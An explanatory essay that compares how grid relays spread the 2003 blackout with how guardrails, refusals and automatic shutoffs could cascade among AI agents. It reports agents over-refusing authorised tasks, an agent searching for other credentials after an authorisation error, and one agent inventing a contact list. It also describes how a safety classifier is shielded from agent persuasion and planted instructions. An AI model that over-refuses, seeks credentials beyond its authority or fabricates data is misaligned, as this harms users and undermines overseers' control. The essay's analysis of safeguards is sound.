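# How local safety interlocks could cause system-wide failures among interacting AI agents

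## Protective devices in power grids and in AI agent systems

An interlock is a device or rule that automatically blocks, disconnects or stops something when a reading crosses a limit. In a household fuse, for example, too much current melts a wire, which breaks the circuit before the wall catches fire. Power grids contain many interlocks because a short circuit can wreck expensive equipment faster than an operator could respond. In several large blackouts, these devices also spread the outage. Each protected its own line or generator by disconnecting it based on a local reading, and the rest of the grid had to make up for the loss. The best-known case is the blackout of 14 August 2003, which affected an area with an estimated 50 million people, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Interim Report* (2003).

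Developers now fit AI agents with interlocks, and some of those agents have begun to depend on one another. Judging whether their safeguards could spread a failure, as protective devices in power grids can, requires some knowledge of both kinds of system.

### How a grid stays in balance

A grid stores very little energy, so generators must produce about as much as customers are using at each moment. Operators monitor this balance by tracking voltage, current and power. Voltage is the electrical pressure that pushes current along a line. Current is the rate of flow, and it heats the line. Power is roughly the product of the two, so when voltage sags, equipment that needs a fixed amount of power draws more current.

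Frequency is the number of back-and-forth cycles that alternating current completes per second. North American grids run at 60 cycles per second, or 60 hertz. Voltage and current differ from place to place, but frequency is nearly the same across a whole connected grid, which makes it a good gauge of the overall balance between supply and demand. FERC (2020), the US federal energy regulator, attributes departures from 60 hertz to a mismatch between the two. Most large generators are heavy spinning machines that turn in step with one another. If customers draw more power than the turbines supply, the difference comes from the machines' rotational energy, so they slow down and the frequency falls.

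A small shortfall in supply partly corrects itself. Electric motors use less energy at a lower frequency, so demand falls slightly and the grid returns to balance somewhere below 60 hertz, according to *Balancing and Frequency Control (Part 1)* by NERC, which sets reliability standards for the North American grid. Operators then raise the output of other generators to bring the frequency back up. A large shortfall is more dangerous. In a petition on its frequency standard, NERC (2019) warned that a failure to maintain frequency can make power plant equipment disconnect to avoid damage, and that this could lead to widespread blackouts. Each generator that disconnects reduces supply, which lowers the frequency further for the generators that remain.

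Circuit breakers and relays work together to disconnect parts of a grid. A circuit breaker is a switch strong enough to interrupt the current in a high-voltage circuit. A relay measures voltage, current or frequency at one point, compares the reading with a limit set by an engineer, and signals the breaker to open if the reading stays past the limit for a set time. Engineers call this a trip. They design many relays to use only local measurements, because a relay that depended on instructions from a distant control room would be slower and would fail whenever the communication link failed. However, a relay that uses only local measurements has no information about how its trip will affect the rest of the grid.

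Suppose three identical power lines run side by side, each carrying 60 megawatts, and the relay on each line trips at 85. A tree touches one line, and that line's relay correctly disconnects it. The 180 megawatts that customers are drawing automatically divide between the two remaining lines, 90 on each. This exceeds the limit, so both relays trip and the customers lose all power, although only one line had a fault. If the lines had been carrying 50 megawatts each, the load on each remaining line would have risen to only 75, and neither relay would have tripped.

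### AI agents and the links between them

An AI agent is a language model that plans, uses tools and acts in a loop with limited human input. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, divides the loop into three steps, in which the model plans how to make progress, acts through its tools and observes the result. The model only produces text. Ordinary software around it turns that text into actions, such as a database query or a payment, and turns the results back into text for the next round. The same software can include approval checkpoints, where the agent must wait for permission.

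Two agents form a system once the behaviour of one can depend on the other. The link may be a message, a call from one program to another, or a folder that both can write to. In a common arrangement, an orchestrator agent divides a job among sub-agents and collects what they return. Coding products already work this way. In another, a router agent sends each request to a specialist and takes no further part. Links can also form between companies, sometimes without anyone planning them. For example, a firm may build an agent to serve human customers and find that some customers have sent their own agents.

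Reid and colleagues concluded from conversations with insurers, banks, online marketplaces and start-ups that deliberate coordination among agents was still rare outside coding in mid-2026. Organisations had many agents but seldom connected them, and where they did, often only one agent was active at a time. There have therefore been few systems in which anyone could have looked for the failures discussed here. Ownership also matters, because a company can inspect and change every safeguard in a system only if it runs all the agents. If an agent belongs to a supplier, the company may not even know what reading will trigger that agent's safeguards.

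### Guardrails, refusals and automatic shutoffs

Three kinds of interlock are common in agent systems. The first is a guardrail, a filter or rule outside the model that checks an agent's inputs, outputs or actions and can block them. It might be a fixed rule, such as a ban on payments above a certain sum, or a second model that scores text for signs of an attack. Of the three, a guardrail is the most like a relay, because it compares a reading with a limit chosen by an engineer.

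A refusal is a model's own decision not to carry out a request. The resemblance to a relay is weaker here because training and instructions make a model more or less inclined to refuse, but there is usually no numerical threshold to set, and a small change in wording can change whether the model refuses. Some refusals are still part of the design. The customer-service agents that Reid and colleagues describe must base every answer on a retrieved document, and they refuse when they find no relevant one.

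An automatic shutoff halts an agent or cuts its access without waiting for a person. It typically responds to the number of consecutive errors, the money spent, or the rate of requests. A stop button differs because the person can check the wider situation before pressing it.

The speed of AI agents creates pressure to install more of all three. A failure can spread through a system before a human supervisor has read the first alert, and Reid and colleagues argue that oversight must therefore rely more on operational guardrails and other controls that scale. Grid engineers made protection automatic for much the same reason.

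### Two ways for a failure to spread

A trip cascade is a chain in which one interlock's action creates the conditions that make others act. Four things must all be true of it:

1. An interlock acts.
2. It acts as it was set. The setting may suit the circumstances badly, but the device is not broken.
3. Its action adds stress somewhere else, in the form of extra load, missing supply or missing information.
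4. Other interlocks act because of that stress.

The three power lines meet every condition. An error cascade is a different kind of failure, in which one agent's wrong output is accepted and passed on by others. Reid and colleagues call this "cascading reliability failures". A mistake that would have stayed within a single agent becomes an input to the next, and its consequences often grow at each step. Free-form messages make this more likely, since a wrong statement in fluent prose looks much like a right one. Building every agent on the same model also makes it more likely, because the agent that receives the mistake may have the same blind spot as the agent that made it.

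A hypothetical insurance company illustrates the difference. Its claims system has five agents. A triage agent receives each claim and directs the work. A document agent extracts the facts from letters and invoices. A fraud agent run by a supplier returns a risk score. An assessment agent decides what the company owes, and a payment agent pays it.

Suppose the document agent misreads a repair bill of $4,800 as $48,000. The fraud agent finds nothing suspicious about the claimant, the assessment agent approves the figure, and the payment agent sends the money. No interlock acts during this error cascade, but one well-placed interlock, such as a rule that holds any payment above $20,000 for a human check, would stop it.

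Suppose instead that every agent reads every document correctly, but a hailstorm doubles the number of claims from 100 an hour to 200. The fraud supplier automatically suspends any client that sends more than 150 requests an hour, a sensible defence against runaway software, so it suspends the insurer. The triage agent's fallback rule then sends claims without a fraud score to the assessment agent for a full review. A full review takes four minutes of computing time instead of the usual one, so the assessment agent's workload rises from 200 minutes an hour to 800. Its own shutoff, which guards against runaway costs, halts it at 480. Overdue claims then reach the payment agent with the assessment field empty, and a rule halts that agent after twenty incomplete requests. The company stops paying claims in the week its customers most need them, even though no agent has made a mistake.

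As with the power lines, the outcome depends on how heavily loaded the system was beforehand. If the fraud agent had dropped out on an ordinary day, full reviews of 100 claims an hour would have required 400 minutes of work each hour. The assessment agent would have stayed under its limit, and customers would have noticed nothing.

The main reason to distinguish the two failures is that they call for different remedies. Adding checks and making them stricter generally helps against an error cascade. Reid and colleagues recommend, among other things, that agents hand over work in fixed fields instead of prose, so that a receiving agent can stop and ask when a field is empty. This is plainly right for a single request. In the hailstorm, however, stopping on empty fields disabled the payment agent, and a stricter limit on the assessment agent would only have halted that agent sooner.

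Real incidents could mix the two. A wrong reading may set off the first trip, as when an agent mistakes ordinary traffic for an attack. A trip may also leave a gap that the next agent fills with a guess, which then spreads as an error.

### What "cascading failure" usually means for agents

Most published warnings about cascading failures among agents concern errors or attacks that spread. The most widely used list of agent risks is the *Top 10 for Agentic Applications for 2026*, which OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, published in December 2025 after review by more than 100 experts (OWASP, 2025). Its eighth entry is "Cascading Failures". *Agentic Security*, a presentation by the project's co-lead, summarises the entry as a single fault or malicious event that spreads across interlinked agents and does more harm as each acts on it (Sotiropoulos, 2026). *OWASP Top 10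 for Agentic Applications*, which announced the list, called its risks "not theoretical" and attached a named incident or exploit to six of the ten, but not to cascading failures (Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, 2025).

One of Sotiropoulos's examples does involve interlocks. A detection agent mistakes harmless network traffic for a coordinated attack. Defence agents downstream accept the alert and run their automated responses, and the organisation suffers "cascading shutdowns" with no attacker present. This is close to a trip cascade but not quite one, because the shutdowns, as described, all follow from the same false alert, not from strain that one shutdown puts on another part of the network. Withdrawing the alert would remove the reason for all of them. The insurer's problem would not be solved in the same way, because by the time the supplier lifts its suspension, the assessment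 and payment agents have halted for separate reasons.

A separate OWASP guide, on scoring the severity of agent vulnerabilities, describes a scenario closer to a trip cascade. Corrupted data from a compromised customer-service agent makes loan and fraud-detection agents fail their validation checks. The agents treat the failures as temporary and keep retrying until they overwhelm the core systems. As in a trip cascade, a check adds load elsewhere, but the scenario ends with fraudulent transactions getting past the safeguards rather than with more safeguards acting. The guide presents this as an example, not as a report of a real incident.

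Researchers and officials who met in Singapore in May 2026 to set priorities for AI safety agreed that failures arising between agents are a distinct risk that testing each agent alone will miss. They included feedback loops and correlated failures in this category, along with transmitted errors. A trip cascade would also belong there. But the remedies they list are mostly further limits and checks, such as caps on how much damage one agent can do and a rule check before every sensitive action.

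Error cascades among agents have been documented. Reid and colleagues describe one from the AI Village, a public experiment in which agents from several companies share a workspace. One agent invented a contact list of 93 people, another created an empty file to hold it, and four agents spent four days looking for the contents. Such cases don't settle whether a trip cascade among agents has been observed, or whether one could happen. It is doubtful that one agent's stopping would add stress to the others. When a power line trips, its load shifts to the neighbouring lines at once, whatever anybody intended. When an agent stops, its work may wait. The work moves to another agent only if someone has written a fallback rule like the insurer's, or if other agents keep retrying or look for another route by themselves.

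## How relays mistook heavy load for a fault in the 2003 blackout

As power lines tripped during the blackout of 14 August 2003, their load shifted to other lines. Distance relays, the most common protection on long-distance power lines, then got the same readings from healthy but heavily loaded lines as they would from a short circuit. Relays tripped fourteen important lines on such readings in less than five minutes.

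### How a distance relay works

A fault is a short circuit, as when a line touches a tree and current escapes to the ground. The current surges and the voltage nearby collapses. A relay could respond to high current alone, but the current that a fault draws depends on how much generation stands behind it. A fixed current limit would therefore cover a long stretch of line on one day and a short stretch on another. A distance relay avoids this problem by dividing the voltage by the current:

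Z = V / I

Z is the apparent impedance, in ohms. Impedance is a circuit's opposition to alternating current. In normal operation, most of the opposition comes from customers' equipment, and Z is high. During a fault, the current bypasses the customers, so little remains between the relay and the fault except the wire. A wire's impedance is proportional to its length, so Z also gives the distance to the fault. On a line with a total impedance of 60 ohms, a reading of 30 ohms means the fault is halfway along.

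An engineer sets a limit in ohms, called the reach, and the relay treats any lower reading as a fault within that distance. Most distance relays have three such limits, each defining a zone, according to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *Final Report on the August 14, 2003 Blackout* (2004). Zone 1 covers the nearest 80% of the line and trips with no deliberate delay. Zone 2 covers the whole line and a little more, and trips after a short delay. It handles faults near the far end, where the relay can't measure precisely enough to tell whether a fault is just inside the line or just beyond it. The delay gives a second relay at the far end, which can act at once, time to clear the fault from its side.

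Zone 3 is a backup for equipment at the next substation, so it reaches well past the end of the line and waits one to two seconds before acting. If a breaker at that substation fails to open, the fault keeps drawing current until a relay farther back cuts the supply. The 345-kilovolt Sammis-Star line ran from the Sammis power plant to the Star substation in northern Ohio. According to NERC's *August 14, 2003, Blackout* (2004), engineers had chosen the line's zone 3 setting to detect a fault on the lower-voltage side of a transformer at Star in case a breaker failed.

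### Why heavy load resembles a distant fault

The farther a relay reaches, the higher the impedance it must treat as a fault. Heavy load lowers the impedance the relay measures, V / I. When a line drops out, the remaining lines carry more current and the voltage in the area usually sags, and both changes lower V / I. If the reach is long enough and the load heavy enough, the measured impedance falls within the range the relay treats as a fault.

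The overlap is easier to calculate in terms of power. ABB, a manufacturer of relays, gives this formula in one of its manuals:

Z = V² / S

V is the voltage between two of the line's three conductors, in kilovolts, and S is the total power, in megavolt-amperes (MVA). One MVA is close to one megawatt under ordinary conditions. V is squared because a voltage sag both lowers V and raises the current, I, in the fraction V / I.

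As an illustration, suppose a 345-kilovolt line has a zone 3 reach of 88 ohms. This is an invented figure, not the setting of a line in Ohio, and the calculation ignores the angle between voltage and current. The relay trips when the power exceeds:

- at full voltage, 345² / 88 ≈ 1,353 MVA
- at 85% voltage, (0.85 × 345)² / 88 ≈ 977 MVA

A 15% fall in voltage removes 28% of the line's usable capacity. Suppose the line carries a steady 1,100 MVA. At full voltage its apparent impedance is 108 ohms, well above the limit. At 85% voltage it is 78 ohms, and the relay trips even though customers are drawing the same power and the line has no fault. NERC's *Increase Line Loadability by Enabling Load Encroachment Functions of Digital Relays* (2005) adopted 85% as a test value because investigators of the 2003 blackout had observed that voltage when the grid was in an extreme condition but not yet cascading.

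A distance relay's reach can also depend on the angle between voltage and current. In an alternating-current circuit, the peaks of current can lag behind the peaks of voltage, and engineers express this lag in degrees. A fault on a high-voltage line typically produces a lag of 75 degrees or more, while ordinary load produces a much smaller one. Many distance relays therefore have their full reach at the angle typical of a fault and a shorter reach at the angles typical of load.

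An example in the 2005 document shows that the difference may not be enough. Two 345-kilovolt lines of 60 ohms each run end to end, and a relay at the start of the first must detect a fault at the far end of the second. With a safety margin of 30 ohms, its zone 3 reach is 150 ohms at 85 degrees. Because the relay's operating region is circular, its reach is only about 86 ohms at 30 degrees, the angle NERC used for a stressed grid. At 85% voltage, a load of roughly 1,970 amperes brings the reading down to 86 ohms. The first line has an emergency limit of 2,000 amperes, so the relay would disconnect it just before it reached a load that its owner considered tolerable in an emergency.

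The zone 3 delay offers little protection against this error. A delay of a second or two gives nearer relays time to clear a real fault and filters out brief disturbances, but an overload can last for many minutes. The Task Force noted that before 2003, many regions of the United States and Canada had stopped using zone 3 relays on lines of 230 kilovolts and above because of this weakness.

### Trees, failed alarms and the first lost lines

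The trouble on 14 August began with real faults. FirstEnergy, the utility serving the Cleveland and Akron area, lost three 345-kilovolt lines at 15:05, 15:32 and 15:41. All three had touched trees that the company had allowed to grow too close, and none was above its emergency rating at the time. The relays detected the short circuits and correctly disconnected the lines.

Each line that failed pushed more power onto the remaining lines. After the second failure, the load on the Star-South Canton line rose from 82% to 120% of its normal rating, and ten minutes later it became the third line to fail. Power then shifted onto the smaller 138-kilovolt lines, sixteen of which eventually failed. Customers in and around Akron who together used about 600 megawatts lost power.

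FirstEnergy's operators did not know until about 15:45 that they had lost any lines, despite a series of telephone calls from neighbouring companies and power plants. Their alarm software had stopped working at 14:14 without their knowledge, and their control room had no wall map showing which lines were out. One operator suggested that the trouble might be "somebody else's problem". At 15:46 an operator at the Perry nuclear plant rang for the third time, warning that its generator was close to tripping.

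Neighbouring grid operators had better information than FirstEnergy, but theirs was also incomplete. PJM, which coordinates the grid in the mid-Atlantic states, called FirstEnergy at 15:56 to say that the Sammis-Star line appeared to be above its emergency rating. FirstEnergy could not confirm this. Investigators later found that FirstEnergy was using an emergency rating of 1,310 MVA for the line, while PJM and others were using 1,076 MVA.

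The Task Force sorted the causes of the blackout's initial phase into four groups, none of which concerned relay settings. FirstEnergy and its regional reliability council had not understood how vulnerable the area was, FirstEnergy's operators did not recognise that the grid was deteriorating that afternoon, the company had not managed its trees, and the organisations overseeing reliability gave too little help in diagnosing the problem.

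Investigators calculated that FirstEnergy could still have prevented the blackout just before the Sammis-Star line tripped by cutting 1,500 megawatts of demand around Cleveland and Akron. The company had no automatic system for doing this, and its operators did not try to do it by hand because they had seen no reason to for most of the afternoon.

### From Sammis-Star to the collapse

Shortly after 16:00, the most heavily loaded line on FirstEnergy's system was the 138-kilovolt Dale-West Canton line. It had been carrying between 160% and 180% of its normal rating for about twenty minutes when it sagged into a tree and tripped at 16:05:55. Much of its power shifted to the Sammis-Star line. Two seconds after Dale-West Canton tripped, a zone 3 relay disconnected Sammis-Star.

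There was no fault on or near that line. It was carrying 2,850 amperes, which NERC put at 130% of its emergency rating. At full voltage, that current would give an apparent impedance of about 70 ohms, but the voltage was well below normal, which made the impedance lower still. The line was also carrying almost ten times as much reactive power as earlier in the day. Reactive power maintains the magnetic fields in motors and transformers, and a heavy flow of it makes the current lag further behind the voltage. This moved the apparent impedance towards the angle at which the relay had its longest reach.

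This was a false trip, in which an interlock acts when it should not, although the Task Force found that the relay had operated as designed. The relay responded to an overload as if it were a short circuit, which can do severe damage within seconds. Somebody did need to reduce the line's load, but equipment can often carry an overload for minutes.

The trip cut the 345-kilovolt route from southeastern to northern Ohio, and the displaced power moved to lines farther west. The grid remained stable for about three minutes, with power flows settling into a new pattern after each loss. Then another two important lines tripped, seven seconds apart. The Galion-Ohio Central-Muskingum line tripped at 16:08:59. It is only partly an example of a relay mistaking load for a fault, because the line had real faults to ground as well as a zone 3 trip. The East Lima-Fostoria Central line tripped at 16:09:06,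 when a zone 3 relay responded to high current at a voltage of only 80%. At that voltage, the relay in the earlier illustration would trip at 866 MVA, a little under two-thirds of its limit at full voltage.

With those routes gone, northern Ohio drew its power through Michigan. The flow from Michigan into FirstEnergy's area rose from 200 megawatts to 2,300. Lines across Michigan then began to trip. Some had zone 2 relays that engineers had set to reach far beyond the end of the line, like zone 3 relays. These zone 2 relays had no deliberate delay. Altogether, zone 3 relays or their equivalent tripped thirteen important lines after Sammis-Star, between 16:06:01 and 16:10:38.6.

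The last of the thirteen lines to disconnect ran along the southern shore of Lake Erie and connected northern Ohio to Pennsylvania. Cleveland, Toledo and Detroit were still drawing power, and the only major route left to them was through Ontario. Power surged counter-clockwise around the lake, from Pennsylvania through New York and Ontario into Michigan. The flow from Ontario into Michigan rose from a few hundred megawatts to a peak of 3,700, and within about a second it reversed to 2,100 megawatts toward Ontario.

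These swings ended before a typical zone 3 delay would run out, but zone 1 has no delay. *Relay Performance During Major System Disturbances* (Tziouvaras, 2006) identified zone 1 as the part of a distance relay most likely to trip during such a swing. Two lines between Pennsylvania and New York, 177 and 207 miles long, were among the first to trip. Zone 1 covers a fixed share of a line's impedance, so its limit in ohms is higher on a long line, and a swing is more likely to cross it. The readings again resembled a fault, this time because of a surge lasting seconds rather than a steady overload.

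By 16:10:45 the northeastern United States and most of Ontario had separated from the grid to the south and west. This area had been importing power and now had too little generation. It broke into smaller pieces, a few of which survived. Generators tripped during the breakup, some to guard against conditions that did not justify tripping, and by 16:13 more than 508 generating units at 265 power plants had shut down.

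### Whether slower relays would have limited the blackout

According to investigators, if the zone 2 and zone 3 relays had not acted so quickly, the overloaded lines would have stayed in service while their conductors heated up, stretched and sagged, until each one touched something and tripped on a real fault. The Task Force estimated that this could have taken as long as 20 to 30 minutes, based partly on the Dale-West Canton line, which had lasted about 20 minutes under a severe overload. The grid would probably have remained stable in the meantime, and operators might have recognised the danger and cut demand in Ohio.

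The investigators concluded that the relays in Ohio and Michigan "did not cause the blackout", but they were certain that the relays "greatly expanded and accelerated the spread of the cascade".

The evidence that the relays accelerated the cascade is strong. Investigators worked from recorded trip times and relay data, and their computer model closely matched the measured flows and voltages up to 16:10:40, by which time all fourteen lines had tripped. The relays also shared a weakness, which led the Task Force to call them the "common mode of failure" behind the cascade's geographic spread. A common-mode failure is one in which many components fail together because they share a design, setting or supplier.

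It is harder to judge how much smaller the blackout would have been, because that depends on what people would have done with the extra time. FirstEnergy's operators had already let an hour pass since the first tree contact. They had not trained for emergencies on a simulator and could disconnect few customers by remote control. But by 15:45 they had begun to understand the situation, and operators at neighbouring companies were discussing the overloads. The Task Force therefore wrote only that effective action was possible.

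Sammis-Star's rating reflected the limits of substation equipment, not the temperature of the wire, so according to NERC sagging was not an issue. Because the estimate of 20 to 30 minutes is based on sagging, it does not show how long Sammis-Star would have lasted if its relay had not tripped it.

Even so, NERC's 2005 document endorsed the view that protection should leave operators 15 minutes after an extreme event to take emergency action, including cutting demand. Automatic systems that cut demand need only seconds, but they too must finish before a zone 3 relay's delay runs out.

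The relays also prevented damage. Tziouvaras, who worked for a relay manufacturer, argued that in most major disturbances relays stop the trouble from spreading, and that unwanted trips only sometimes contribute to a blackout. On 14 August, the trips along the border between Pennsylvania and New York helped to cut off the northeast, which then collapsed, but they also kept the surge out of the areas to the south and west, most of which never lost power. Relays that shut down generators protected them from damage, leaving them available for the restart. Removing the relays, or slowing all of them down, would have reduced the risk of unwanted trips but increased the risk that the disturbance would spread or damage equipment.

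### The limits of a local reading

The Task Force found that all the zone 2 and zone 3 relays in the cascade had operated according to their settings. Those settings assumed that a low apparent impedance means a fault, and that assumption failed. A relay at one end of a line may record the same voltage and current whether there is a short circuit beyond the next substation, where a breaker has stuck, or the line is healthy but carrying power that other lines have dropped. The relay should trip if there is a short circuit, but tripping a line that is only overloaded adds load to other lines that are already close to their limits.

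More information can help relays distinguish heavy load from a fault. A fault changes the impedance abruptly, whereas the load on Sammis-Star had been growing for some time, so a record of recent readings would have provided some evidence that the line had no fault. Some newer relays compare the current at both ends of a line, and Tziouvaras reported that power swings do not affect them.

Even a relay that correctly identified an overload could not determine whether the rest of the grid could absorb the load. At 16:05:57, that depended on which other lines were out of service, how much power was flowing towards Michigan, and how far the voltage had fallen around Cleveland. No relay measured all three. Several control rooms each had part of the information, but none had put it all together.

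## What happens when a guardrail, refusal or shutoff acts inside an agent system

The relays in Ohio could not distinguish a short circuit from a heavy load because both produced the same reading. Guardrails on AI agents face a similar problem. A command to delete a thousand files looks the same whether the owner wanted it or an attacker planted it, and the guardrail must decide from a limited record. Unlike an open breaker, which carries no current, a blocked agent usually keeps working, and its next step determines how far the effects of the block spread.

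### One trip, step by step

Claude Code is a coding agent made by Anthropic. In its "auto mode", a second model, the classifier, allows or blocks the agent's actions so that the user doesn't have to approve each one. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's log of incidents. A user asks the agent to "clean up old branches", meaning parallel versions of the code. The agent lists the branches on a shared server, picks those that match a pattern, and issues a command to delete them.

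Some actions, such as reading a file, run without a check. A delete command goes to the classifier, which receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot argue the classifier into approving an action. It also removes tool results, because an attacker could have hidden instructions in them.

The classifier first decides quickly whether to block, under instructions to err on the side of blocking. If it decides to block, it examines the same input again and reasons at length before making a final decision. The wording of its instructions, which include more than twenty default rules about what to block, sets its threshold, whereas a relay has a numerical limit such as its reach in ohms. Here it blocks the command because the deletion is irreversible and the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

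The agent receives the denial as the result of its tool call, with a reason and an instruction to look for a safer path, and then continues working. The software also counts denials, which can trigger a second interlock, an automatic shutoff with a numerical limit. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the software stops the agent and turns to the user. If no user is present, it terminates the process.

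*LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) compares each tool call with formal rules, using the current database and a history of earlier actions. It blocks a call if any required evidence is missing. *MAS-Guard* (Kachuee, Htut and colleagues, 2026) also checks messages and handoffs between agents. If several of its checks disagree about the same event, it applies the strictest verdict.

A guardrail can also compare a score with a fixed threshold, but a threshold that suits one kind of work may not suit another. *RAIL Guard* (2026) scored the outputs of four models against a threshold of 7.0. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored below it on 46.1% of coding outputs and 0.5% of customer-service outputs.

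### What the calling agent receives

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* lists three forms in which a block on the company's own models can reach the calling program. When a classifier intervenes, a field in the response gives "refusal" as the reason for stopping. When a request fails a validation check, the program gets an error code. When the model itself refuses, the program gets ordinary text that differs from an answer only in its meaning.

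A classifier's block is easy to overlook. According to Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback*, the response has the status code 200, which normally means success. If the classifier blocks the response before any output, the content is empty, so a program that checks only the status code would record a successful call that returned nothing. If the classifier intervenes partway through an answer, Anthropic tells developers to discard the partial answer.

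Another possibility is model fallback, in which a different, usually weaker model answers the blocked request. When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it used classifiers to detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities into a competitor. The less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answered those requests instead, and users saw a notice.

Another safeguard, which applied to requests for help in building advanced language models, was hidden from users. Fortune (2026) described it as a default to a less capable model. But the system card, Anthropic's technical document on the model, stated that Fable 5 would not fall back to another model and that the safeguard would limit Fable 5's effectiveness without informing the user (quoted in Willison, 2026). After complaints from AI researchers, Anthropic announced within days that it would replace the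 hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus 4.8.

Secretly weakening an answer would be especially awkward in a system of agents. An agent that receives an error can report it or try something else, but if it receives a deliberately weakened answer, it has no sign that an interlock has acted. It may then pass the answer on as normal work, which would start an error cascade.

Visible fallback has complications too. Developers who use Anthropic's API must turn it on themselves. Once a conversation has fallen back, later requests go straight to the fallback model for about an hour, even if they would have passed the original check. If the fallback model is overloaded or has reached its rate limit, the caller gets the original refusal, so Anthropic warns developers to reserve enough capacity.

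### What the guardrail has no information about

A guardrail may lack the context needed to recognize a legitimate action. For example, the classifier in Anthropic's auto mode cannot distinguish a job ID that an agent found in a database from one it made up, because the classifier does not receive the database's reply. Anthropic accepted this limitation to protect against planted instructions. It has since given the classifier more context, including whether a code repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work.

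Delegation makes it harder to tell who authorised a task. When an orchestrator gives a sub-agent a task, the instruction appears where a user's message normally would, so every task looks user-authorised to a classifier monitoring the sub-agent. Anthropic therefore runs a check before the handoff, while the record still shows that the orchestrator chose the task. This works only where one company can inspect both sides. Kachuee and colleagues point out that a third-party agent may expose only the messages it sends and receives.

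The user's messages and the agent's tool calls also may not show what a block would disrupt, such as three other agents waiting for a result or a payment that must go out by five o'clock. A relay on a power line similarly lacks information about how disconnecting the line would affect the rest of the grid.

Legitimate work is most likely to look like an attack when both involve the same actions. For example, security staff probe their own systems for weaknesses, and biologists study dangerous viruses to develop treatments. Guardrails can also block unfamiliar routine work. Anthropic tells organisations to list their trusted repositories, storage and domains so that auto mode "stops blocking routine internal operations". Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in June 2026 the question "What is protein?" triggered a switch to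 a weaker model, though Fable 5 soon answered it normally. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that the checks also cover files, search results and stored memories, so text the user didn't write may trigger a switch.

The comparison with relays is weaker in one respect. In Ohio, each trip put more load on the remaining lines, which made the next misreading more likely. The guardrail tests described below did not measure whether false trips become more common when an agent system is already in trouble. There is some reason to expect this, because engineers dealing with an outage may restart machines in bulk, revoke passwords and copy data off failing systems, and a guardrail could misclassify any of these as sabotage or theft.

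One of Anthropic's examples contains a short chain of this kind. An agent met an authorisation error partway through a task and began searching for other credentials, which auto mode blocks. The first interlock had led the agent to do something that would trip a second. But the second block was justified, and the chain involved only one agent.

### How often guardrails and refusals stop sound work

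Anthropic tested auto mode's classifier on 10,000 real tool calls from its own employees. The quick first stage alone blocked 8.5% of harmless calls. Adding the second stage reduced this to 0.4%, but it also raised the share of overreaching actions that got through from 6.6% to 17%, measured on a separate set of 52 real actions that had gone beyond what the user wanted. *GuardianAgentBench* (2026), which tested agents on 580 scenarios, reports a similar false-positive rate of 0.5% for its own guardrail.

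The share of sessions with at least one block is higher than the share of actions blocked, because a session contains many actions. Fable 5's safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions at launch. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, found that users were interrupted at least once in about 7% of chats in its automatic review mode. At the software company Gusto, about 10% of auto-mode sessions included a denial, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). These figures combine justified blocks with false trips, so they only indicate how often agents have to deal with a block.

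False refusals are much more common when the work looks dangerous. *AgentBoundary* (Yang, Mi and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 combinations of models and agent software on 1,000 sets of matched tasks in a simulated environment. In each set, one version of the task looked risky but was authorised, and another looked routine but required a forbidden action. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 behaved safely on 99.5% of the forbidden tasks but completed only 28.7% of the authorised ones. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 99.9% and 40.4%.

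An agent can also fail an authorised task through lack of skill, so the 71.3% of authorised tasks that GPT-5.5 didn't complete were not all refusals. Two other results suggest that excessive caution was a large part of the problem. The open model Qwen3.8-27B completed 37.1% of the authorised tasks, while an "uncensored" version completed 90.2% but was much less safe on the forbidden ones. And when Yang and colleagues added a small model trained to correct the agent's reasoning before each action, GPT-5.5's completion rate doubled to 57.8% with no loss of safety on the disguised forbidden tasks. Adding GuardAgent instead, a guardrail that writes and runs code to check tool calls, lowered the rate to 18.2%.

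The tasks were adapted from harmful ones and meant to be hard to judge, so these percentages do not describe ordinary work. They better indicate what might happen when an agent's normal work begins to resemble misuse.

A guardrail can also stop sound work while operating as configured if its settings don't suit the work, as happened with the zone 3 relays. In one of Sankar and colleagues' tests, the guardrail let agents read records but not change anything. Agents' success on harmless tasks fell from 53.1% to 12.5%, because many of the tasks required changes. Success did not fall in the telecoms tasks, which required no changes.

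Replacing guardrails with human approval would not necessarily help. Anthropic hired 1,053 testers for a coding study and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each tester's approval requests. The testers caught 13.6% of these commands, while auto mode blocked 89%.

### Many checks in a row

A low false-trip rate can still stop a large share of long jobs. Suppose every check has the same probability p of stopping sound work, and a single trip ends the run. If the checks are independent, the share of sound runs that n checks stop is:

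1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each check has a 1% false-positive rate, 12 checks stop 11.4% of sound runs and 50 checks stop 39.5%. The table also includes the two rates that Anthropic measured, 0.4% for its full classifier and 8.5% for the first stage alone.

| False-trip rate per check | Sound runs stopped by 12 checks | Sound runs stopped by 50 checks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4% | 4.7% | 18.2% |
| 1% | 11.4% | 39.5% |
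| 8.5% | 65.6% | 98.8% |

Real agents do better than this if they can recover from a block. If each check trips falsely 1% of the time, but half of those trips lead only to a retry, the effective rate is 0.5%, and 50 checks stop 22.2% of runs. This is partly why Anthropic chose to let the agent continue after a denial. When Kachuee and colleagues used several checks together, their agents' success rate on harmless tasks stayed within the range of statistical uncertainty for agents with no guardrail. The formula shows how adding checks increases the share of runs stopped when every trip is final, and it doesn't forecast the results of a particular system.

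Correlation between checks changes the result further. Suppose 2% of runs involve biology, and each check trips on half of those runs but never on any others. The average false-trip rate is still 1%. Twelve checks now stop about 2% of all runs instead of 11.4%, but they stop almost every biology run. Users outside biology would see no false trips, while a biology laboratory could lose the use of its whole system. Trying again would seldom help, because the subject matter is what trips the checks.

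The same reasoning applies to auto mode's shutoff. If the classifier wrongly blocked each call with an independent probability of 0.4%, the chance of it wrongly blocking three given calls in a row would be about one in 16 million. But if the agent is working with a company server missing from the trusted list, the classifier may block every sensible attempt for the same reason, making three denials in a row likely.

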